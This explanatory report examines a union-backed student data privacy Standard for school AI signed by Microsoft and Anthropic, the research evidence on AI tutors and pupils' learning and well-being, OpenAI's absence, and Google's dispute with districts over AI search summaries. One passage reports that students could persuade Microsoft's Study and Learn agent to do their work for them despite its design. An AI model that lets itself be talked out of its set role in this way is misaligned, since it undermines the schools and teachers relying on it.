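Kelly Clancy, the Brooklyn parent, called the Standard "a giant nothingburger", mainly because, according to Keierleber, she thought it failed to deal adequately with AI's effects on pupils' learning and well-being. Judging by the text, she is largely right about learning. Her criticism is weaker on well-being, which the Standard does address, though mainly by trying to prevent serious harm.

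The most important clause on well-being is the ban on companion chatbots. Microsoft must also evaluate its safeguards for subjects such as self-harm and abuse, and give pupils and families a way to report harm. These clauses could help a child in crisis a great deal, but they would do much less for a pupil who slowly loses confidence in her writing because a chatbot always writes better than she does.

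No clause in the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement requires evidence that a product helps pupils learn. The closest is Microsoft's promise to fund an independent study of equity and accessibility. The researchers will choose their own questions, so they could measure learning, but they don't have to. Principle 8 says that equity and accessibility are "validated through evidence", and it lets the Academy suspend a product until Microsoft provides that evidence. The Standard could have included a similar rule for learning.

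Microsoft isn't allowed to use covered data for research, so it can't study pupils' conversations to find out how AI affects their learning and well-being. Districts will probably have to organise much of that research themselves.

THE Journal describes the December guide as an effort to reassure parents about "independent learning" as well as privacy and safety. A district can't enforce the guide, so no contract term backs the reassurance about learning.

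### The study behind Spelhaug's reply

Spelhaug answers such worries by distinguishing casual, unsupervised use of AI, which can hold pupils back, from use that helps them explore their course materials. EdSurge's report of this distinction links to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's account of an experiment on AI and note-taking. The link is in Keierleber's paraphrase, so Spelhaug may not have had the experiment in mind. The experiment is still a good test of his claim, and eight of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft Research.

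For *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 from seven English secondary schools in 2024 and analysed results from 344. Each pupil spent 10 to 15 minutes on each of two history passages of nearly 400 words, one on apartheid and the other on the Cuban missile crisis. For one passage, every pupil used a chatbot without taking notes. For the other, the researchers randomly assigned pupils to take notes either with or without the chatbot. Three days later the pupils took an unannounced test.

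These were the average scores:

| Test | Group 1: chatbot | Group 1: notes | Group 2: chatbot | Group 2: chatbot and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from the passage (out of 20) | 8.8 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Understanding (out of 12) | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Everything they could remember (out of 50) | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Pupils who only took notes did better than pupils who only used the chatbot on all three measures, with effect sizes of 0.44 for facts, 0.38 for understanding and 0.21 for free recall. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 moderate. Taking notes as well as using the chatbot helped much less, with effect sizes of 0.13 for facts and 0.14 for understanding, and did not improve free recall. This is probably partly because about a quarter of the pupils who did both copied most of their notes from the chatbot.

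The pupils misjudged what had helped them. In the group that compared the chatbot with notes, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes, and on average they rated the chatbot as more helpful. A school that judged Study and Learn by whether pupils liked it could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

The experiment gives Spelhaug some support. Pupils used the chatbot to explore, and 90% of them asked at least once for more information or a deeper explanation. One asked why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela. The test covered only the passages, so it didn't measure any wider knowledge the pupils gained.

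But the pupils were not really using the chatbot casually. They worked in classrooms with a researcher or teacher present, after watching a demonstration and reading advice on using the chatbot to understand a text. They still learned less from it than from taking notes. If guidance makes AI useful, it has to be more than brief instructions and an adult in the room. Kreijkes and colleagues recommend proper training. They also suggest that pupils question the chatbot first and then take notes without it, which a teacher could try right away.

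The experiment can't show whether the chatbot did harm, because no group just read the passage. The chatbot also ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old in 2024. Its instructions were to define words, explain concepts and summarise, so it was more like ordinary Copilot Chat than Study and Learn, which is supposed to ask questions.

### Help with understanding, or finished homework?

Better evidence supports the other half of Spelhaug's claim, that careless use does damage. Fortune (2026) reported on a study of 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12. With AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished 30% faster, but their monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months.

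In Stanford University's November 2026 review of research on AI in schools, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe a randomised trial with a similar pattern. About 1,000 high school students in Türkiye practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better during practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. Another group's chatbot withheld answers and used guidance from teachers, which reduced the harm.

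Microsoft's own researchers had pointed out the underlying problem in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review for educators that distinguishes the needs of schools from those of industry, where chatbots first proved useful for productivity. Finishing a report in half the time usually benefits an employee, but a pupil who finishes an essay that quickly may have skipped the work that would have taught her to write.

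The Stanford review, the best guide to how far this evidence goes, covers studies that can show cause and effect, either because they randomly assign people to use AI or because they have a carefully chosen comparison group. It included 20 studies by March 2026 and 52 by November, counting papers published up to the end of June. Of the 28 new studies of AI for students, only five took place in American schools. Most of the rest involved university students, who have more practice at managing their own work.

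Walker and colleagues conclude that AI tends to help learning more when it explains unfamiliar material than when it does the student's work, though neither use helps reliably. They found no good evidence on whether gains last. In the new American studies, the longest follow-ups that showed a benefit came about a week after the lesson.

Study and Learn is meant to withhold answers, and tutors that do this have a mixed record. In a trial with 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan, those who used ChatGPT's Study Mode, which also teaches by asking questions, scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than those who got feedback from classmates or no extra help. But in a trial with 199 American college students, those who received the answer and an explanation immediately did better afterwards than those whose chatbot started with encouragement and hints. The two results don't necessarily conflict,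 because an adult who already knows how to study may learn well from a clear explanation, while a 14-year-old may just copy it. Still, a school can't assume that a tutor works because it asks questions.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 show how much results can vary. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, published *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* in June. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, followed in August and covered middle schools in Tennessee. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, came out in October and covered an American university.

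| Trial | Tool | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Google's Gemini, in a tutoring mode | 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee | Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor | 18 middle schools | Small gains, much like those from Khan Academy without the tutor |
| US university | An AI tutor built into courses | 30 instructors and their students | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

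A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A pupil in the middle of the class would rise to about the 60th percentile with a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, or fall to about the 36th with a loss of 0.37.

Pupils in the Sierra Leone trial made impressive gains, which Google DeepMind puts at more than a year of typical progress in eight weeks. Josh Golin of Fairplay therefore went too far when he said there was no evidence that AI products teach children effectively, although he was speaking of products in general. Teachers in the trial used the tutor in a highly structured way. They included it in half of their maths lessons, set the objectives and led class discussions, and pupils worked in pairs. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from the pair work and discussion. The stronger pupils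 gained most, which is worrying for anyone who hopes AI tutors will help those who are behind.

Pupils in the Tennessee trial seldom used the AI tutor, so the trial shows the effect of making a tutor available, which may be smaller than the effect of regular use. That is still the more useful result for an administrator, because turning on Study and Learn doesn't ensure that pupils will use it.

Walker and colleagues include another American trial, by Oreopoulos and others, with 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools. Its AI tutor gave hints and explanations during maths practice. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly, completed fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test. The tutor helped with one practised question, and only when the software required three correct answers in a row before pupils could move on.

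The university result is a reason not to assume that a tutor is harmless. But the students were adults, and a 13-year-old in a supervised class might use a tutor quite differently.

None of the three trials used a Microsoft product. Google tested its own tutor, and the Tennessee schools used Khan Academy's. The participants' ages don't match Microsoft's age rules well either. Many American middle school pupils are 11 or 12, too young for Copilot Chat or Study and Learn, and the university students were past school age. A district that wants to know about 15-year-olds has to guess from results for younger and older students.

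### Evidence on Microsoft's own tools

None of the 52 studies in the Stanford review tested Study and Learn, and there doesn't appear to be a published trial of it. One reason may be that the agent is new. Microsoft's white paper on it dates from 2026, which hasn't left enough time to run a trial lasting a school year and write it up.

The only Microsoft-owned AI tool named in the review's summaries is GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. In a trial with 22 novice and intermediate programmers at an American university, it improved their work while they used it, but not when they repeated the tasks without it about a week later. The trial was too small, and its tasks too different from schoolwork, for schools to learn much from it.

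General-purpose Copilot has had at least one trial in schools. The World Bank reported in 2025 that secondary pupils in Nigeria who used it in an after-school English programme made gains. Teachers guided the sessions, so the trial adds to the evidence for supervised use but does not show that a pupil using Study and Learn alone at home would benefit.

Microsoft bases its case for Study and Learn on research into how people learn. *Microsoft's Learning science foundation* describes four ideas behind the agent, including "productive struggle", which means letting pupils struggle with a problem before helping them, and scaffolding, which means reducing support as they improve. These ideas are respectable, but evidence that struggle helps pupils in a well-run lesson doesn't show that a chatbot can judge when a particular pupil has struggled enough.

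*Microsoft's Study and Learn Whitepaper Review*, by a former Microsoft education engineer, argues that Microsoft's evaluation of its Study and Learn agent doesn't show whether anyone learned more. According to the review, Microsoft scored how well the agent coached cooperative learners and asked users to rate it. Users gave two of their lowest marks, 3.65 and 3.56 out of 5, to the level of support and the length of the replies. The review also notes that a large analysis of earlier studies put the effect of productive struggle at 0.36, but mostly among older pupils in science and maths who worked together, while a pupil using Study and Learn usually works alone.

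The engineer also found that students could persuade the agent to do the work for them, which led one university to switch it off. Microsoft has since fixed many of the weaknesses. The engineer concludes in the review that Study and Learn suits confident, independent students best and younger, struggling ones worst. This is not a neutral judgement, because the engineer now builds AI agents and wants Microsoft to concentrate on universities. But it fits the result from Sierra Leone, where stronger pupils gained most even with a teacher in charge.

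In *Copilot Study and Learn Gets High Marks*, a Tech & Learning reviewer was more positive and thought the agent guided students better than Copilot's normal mode. This impression could help in choosing between the two, but it comes from one adult.

### Well-being

There is even less research on well-being. Walker and colleagues found little on how routine use of AI for schoolwork affects pupils' emotions or social lives, which is what Clancy was asking about. Most of the studies they did find tested emotional-support tools on university students.

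Some of these results count against the companion ban, but only weakly. In one trial, 134 university students discussed personal dilemmas with AI companions or kept a journal for two weeks. All three kinds of companion improved the students' confidence in dealing with other people. In another, a well-being app helped 486 undergraduates with resilience and loneliness over six weeks, but had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Two weeks is too short for much dependency to develop, and results from undergraduates who volunteered for a study may not apply to lonely 13-year-olds.

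In the most relevant study, researchers gave some of 193 teachers in Türkiye a GPT-4o chatbot for one semester. The teachers used it mainly to produce teaching materials, which they barely edited. Their pupils became less motivated and less confident, even though nobody had told them about the AI. Exam scores did not change on average, but they fell among pupils of the weaker teachers.

This is only one trial, and an earlier one in England found that ChatGPT saved science teachers 25 minutes a week on preparation with no loss of quality in their lesson plans. But the Türkiye trial raises a problem that is absent from most of the debate. New York's moratorium still lets teachers plan lessons with AI, and the AFT's Academy exists to train them to use it. Microsoft's Teach is similar to the chatbot used in Türkiye. The Standard would protect the data that teachers put into Teach, but it has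 no rule covering students whose teachers hand out Teach's output without reading it.

### Two separate decisions for a district

A district can judge most of the privacy terms by reading them. A ban on training AI on pupils' data is worth having even if the tutor doesn't help them learn, so a school that already uses Study and Learn has little reason to wait for a trial before asking for the ban. Clancy's "nothingburger" is unfair to the privacy terms. But she is right that signing the Standard gives a school no reason to start using the product, because a tool can waste pupils' time even when their data is secure.

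Deciding whether to use Study and Learn requires different evidence. Walker and colleagues advise education leaders to test particular tools against their goals, in the schools that will use them. A district could give the agent to half of its tenth-grade biology classes, chosen at random, and teach the other half as usual. Several weeks later, every student would take the same test without AI and answer a few questions about motivation. Administrators could use the controls that the Standard requires for covered products to turn the agent on for some groups and leave it off for others.

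A trial needs about 400 pupils in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, and more if it assigns whole classes instead of individuals. Many districts don't have 800 tenth-graders, so they would have to join with others or ask their state to organise the trial. New York could run one alone, because its high school pilot may include up to 50,000 students. That is enough to find out whether the approved tools help, if the city sets up a fair comparison before the classes begin.

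A district could also ask for a contract term, missing from the Standard, that commits Microsoft to fund an independent trial measuring what pupils can do without the AI and to let the researchers publish whatever they find. Microsoft has already accepted those conditions for the equity study.

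## Have other AI companies made the same commitments?

Anthropic has. When Microsoft published its guide on 2 December, neither OpenAI nor Google had announced that it would.

The AFT hoped from the start that more companies would sign the Standard, and the list of parties in Microsoft's copy has seven blank spaces for them. Anthropic signed a separate copy instead. An addendum records special considerations for each signatory, such as Microsoft's exemption for Speaker Coach, so a district that buys from two signatories should read both agreements.

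### Anthropic's version

The AFT and the UFT announced on 10 November that Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, had signed the agreement. It took effect the same day, according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) in K-12 Dive. Anthropic had said in July that it was working with the union to "align our terms and privacy practices with gold standards they're developing" (Education Week, 2026).

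The relevant product is Claude for Teachers, which Anthropic launched in July for staff at American schools. Pupils cannot have accounts, so the Standard's age controls and limits on AI that acts for students are mostly irrelevant. The data rules still matter, because a teacher may upload a pupil's essay or ask for help with a letter about a pupil's behaviour.

The biggest difference from Anthropic's arrangement is that Microsoft's customers have to ask for the protections. Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers get the Standard automatically, according to the AFT release relayed in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026). If that is right, it is a big improvement, because it protects districts whose administrators have never heard of the Standard.

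But the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic uses the same sentence as Microsoft's to apply the principles to customers who have "opted in". The two accounts are consistent if Anthropic adds the protections to its own terms for schools, which it could do more easily than Microsoft because each district accepts one set of terms for all its teachers. Still, Brad Smith also said in September that every district would be protected, and Microsoft's text didn't support that claim. A district that uses Claude should ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that the Standard is part of its agreement.

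Teachers who sign up on their own are probably not covered by the Standard. Anthropic's support page *Claude for Teachers* says that an individual teacher can get free access with a school email address and accept the terms personally. The Standard covers only use under an agreement between the company and an "educational entity", and a single teacher is not one. Anthropic's own promises still apply to these teachers, including those not to sell student data or use it for advertising.

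It is unclear whether the Standard covers some features of Claude for Teachers, including Claude Code, a programming tool, and Claude Cowork, which carries out office tasks. The Standard excludes general-purpose products for "development, or workplace-assistance", and Anthropic also offers both tools outside schools. A district could argue that the Standard covers them because they came with a product designed for teachers. Teachers can also connect Claude to other companies' services, such as MagicSchool and Canva. The Standard might not apply to what those companies do with the data, so administrators may want to use their power to decide which services teachers can connect.

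In a few places Anthropic's own terms give districts more than the Standard does:

| | The Standard | Anthropic's terms for districts |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Within 180 days of the district starting it, with up to 180 for backups | Within 30 days if the district leaves, unless the law requires Anthropic to keep the data |
| Audits by the district | No clear right | Once a year |
| New subprocessors | "Reasonable" advance notice | Advance notice, with 15 days to object |

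The Standard preserves any stronger protection in a district's contract, so adopting it should not cost a district these terms.

Neither document gives teachers much privacy from their employer. If a district has set up its own Claude organisation, its main administrator can turn on a tool for reading or deleting any member's chats, files and projects, including chats in which a teacher asks how to handle a difficult principal.

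Claude for Teachers is free until 30 July 2028. If Anthropic's two-year commitment runs from 10 November 2026, it will outlast the free offer by a little over three months. Districts have reason to check how their agreement limits Anthropic's liability, because if it caps damages based on what the district paid, the district would recover almost nothing while the product is free.

### OpenAI is still missing

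On 9 September Weingarten said that OpenAI and Anthropic "both have expressed willingness to do this kind of agreement" and that she hoped they would sign soon. OpenAI did not answer Gioino's questions at the time, but within a week it confirmed to the Associated Press that it was discussing a safety and privacy pact with the union, ABC News reported. Anthropic signed two months later. Keierleber's 2 December article mentions only Anthropic as having joined Microsoft.

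The delay is a little surprising, because the drafters evidently had OpenAI in mind. The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft gives an OpenAI service as its example of "zero data retention", meaning that the supplier stores neither the user's prompts nor the chatbot's replies. OpenAI also helps fund the Academy. OpenAI's main product for schools resembles Anthropic's. *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more US school districts*, an OpenAI announcement, describes a tool that is free for verified educators until June 2028 and closed to pupils. OpenAI would therefore have little difficulty meeting the parts of the Standard that would be hardest to meet in a chatbot for children.

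OpenAI has offered districts a data privacy agreement that covers 16 states and is separate from the Standard. It may protect schools well, but the union has no role in enforcing it unless the agreement provides for one. A district offered the agreement could start by checking whether it bans training on de-identified data and how many hours OpenAI has to report a breach.

OpenAI may still sign, since talks can take months even in good faith. So far, Weingarten has nothing public from the company beyond "expressed willingness."

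### Google and the search dispute

Google matters more to schools than either of them because American pupils use its Chromebooks more than any other laptop, and many classes depend on Google Docs and Google Classroom. Weingarten contacted the company before she announced the Microsoft agreement, hoping it would sign too. By mid-September Google had not said whether it would offer similar protections, and it did not respond when the Associated Press asked.

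Microsoft and Anthropic, unlike Google, are founding partners of the Academy. The Standard has therefore not yet attracted a company that had no existing relationship with the union, which it needs to do to become the "industry standard" that Weingarten wants.

Instead, Google spent the autumn in a dispute with schools over AI Overview, the summary its software writes and places among search results. After New York and Los Angeles restricted pupils' use of generative AI in September, schools wanted Google search without the summaries. Google refused and, Keierleber reported, said it would cut off search for any district that opted out of its AI. NPR's *Why is Google cutting off search from AI-free schools?* (2026), published on 13 November, described the cut-off as still to come.

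That same day, a Friday, members of a parents' group called Schools Beyond Screens LA spoke at a meeting of the Los Angeles school board's AI committee. By Monday, the summaries no longer appeared in searches on the district's devices. Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026) reported in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* that the district made no formal announcement. Parents worked out the change by filming their children's laptop screens, and the district then confirmed it to the group.

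Google had already taken its position when the Los Angeles district imposed its block. Some short accounts mention the block before Google's ultimatum, which makes the ultimatum look like retaliation.

The district, which has about half a million pupils, said it had "temporarily suspended" AI Overview so that what pupils see is "age-appropriate and safe". It had announced a block on generative AI for every grade at the start of September, so the summaries had apparently remained available for about 11 weeks of the ban. It is harder for a district to block AI built into a service that pupils already use all day than to block a chatbot's website.

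The week Microsoft released its guide, 39 Democrats in Washington sent federal regulators a letter asking them to investigate Google. The letter does not require the regulators to act.

### Is Google right that it cannot separate them?

Google says it cannot take AI out of its search products. Shanklin (2026), in *LA school district blocks Google's AI search features*, summed up the company's position as AI summaries and search being "a package deal".

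This is partly true if "AI" includes everything that goes into a modern search engine. Search companies have used machine learning for years to interpret queries and rank results, and search would be much worse without it. But schools were objecting to the written summaries. Los Angeles removed those, probably with another company's software, according to Ortutay and colleagues.

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, leaves AI overviews off by default for students. This is better evidence than the Los Angeles block that Google could easily supply a separate version, because the block may only be laptop software hiding a summary that Google has already produced. Even if Google could do the same as Microsoft, it may have good reasons not to, such as the cost of maintaining a separate version or a fear that other customers would ask for it too.

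Google does not appear to have changed its position by early December. TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) still reported that position around the end of November, and Keierleber described the clash as continuing two days later. It is unclear whether a district that hides the summaries with its own software has "opted out" in Google's sense, so Los Angeles may or may not lose its access.

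Schools are considering other search engines, and some are considering dropping Google's products entirely. Losing search alone would be a minor disruption, because pupils can use another search engine on the same laptop. Replacing the laptops, Docs and Classroom would take a large district much longer. Microsoft sells alternatives to most of these products, so it would benefit commercially from looking more accommodating than Google.

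### Would signing the Standard have prevented this?

Signing the Standard in September would not have prevented Google from issuing its November ultimatum, because the Standard's definition of a covered product excludes general-purpose search. Microsoft keeps AI overviews out of pupils' Bing searches by choice, and for the same reason it could turn them on without violating the Standard.

A similar dispute over a covered product would be a harder case. Suppose Microsoft releases its Classroom platform next year and later adds an AI feature that writes a weekly summary of each pupil's progress. A district turns the feature off. Microsoft replies that the platform works only as a whole, and that the district must accept the summaries or stop using the platform.

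Principle 9 would partly help the district, because its rules on notice and administrator control would stop Microsoft from forcing the feature on every school. But it includes no promise that the rest of the product will stay available after administrators turn a feature off.

The district could argue that an "ability to manage settings" means nothing if the district loses the whole platform by using it. That reading is sensible, and the Standard's guiding principle of protecting students when in doubt supports it. But Microsoft would have a good answer in Principle 3, which lets people switch a product's memory off "without losing access to the service". The Standard does not repeat that guarantee for new features, and a court might well conclude that the omission was deliberate.

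The rules against lock-in would not settle the matter either, because they help a district to leave and this one wants to stay.

A district can cover this in its own contract with a sentence such as "If the district disables an AI feature, the supplier will continue to provide the rest of the product on the same terms." The sentence should name search and office software, which the Standard would otherwise leave out. Los Angeles has enough pupils to get a supplier's attention with such a request. A district with 900 pupils probably doesn't, and would have to negotiate jointly with other districts or through its state.

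If Google signed, the Standard would apply to generative AI that Google designed mainly for schools, such as AI tools in Google Classroom. It would not cover Google Search, and it almost certainly would not cover Google Docs, because Docs is a general-purpose productivity product like Word.

### How many schools do the signatories reach?

There does not seem to be a reliable figure for market share. Keierleber calls Google the leading vendor of education technology in American schools, and the Associated Press calls it dominant, but neither gives a number. A single percentage would be hard to interpret anyway, because the market includes laptops, office software, learning platforms and chatbots, and a district can buy Microsoft's software while its pupils work on Chromebooks.

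The available numbers describe adoption instead, and they are vague. For Microsoft, the only figure is the two dozen or so districts that had expressed interest. The AFT (2026) said that its agreement with Anthropic makes the standards enforceable in "thousands" of schools. The United States has about 100,000 public schools, so "thousands" could mean 2% of them or 9%. The two figures can't be added together because one counts districts and the other counts schools, and some schools may appear in both.

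If the AFT is right that the terms apply automatically, Anthropic may already have brought the Standard to more schools than Microsoft has, despite signing two months later. But only teachers use Claude in those schools. So far, the Standard covers pupils who use a chatbot themselves only if their district uses one of Microsoft's covered products and has added the terms to its contract. Microsoft could publish the number of pupils this covers but has not.
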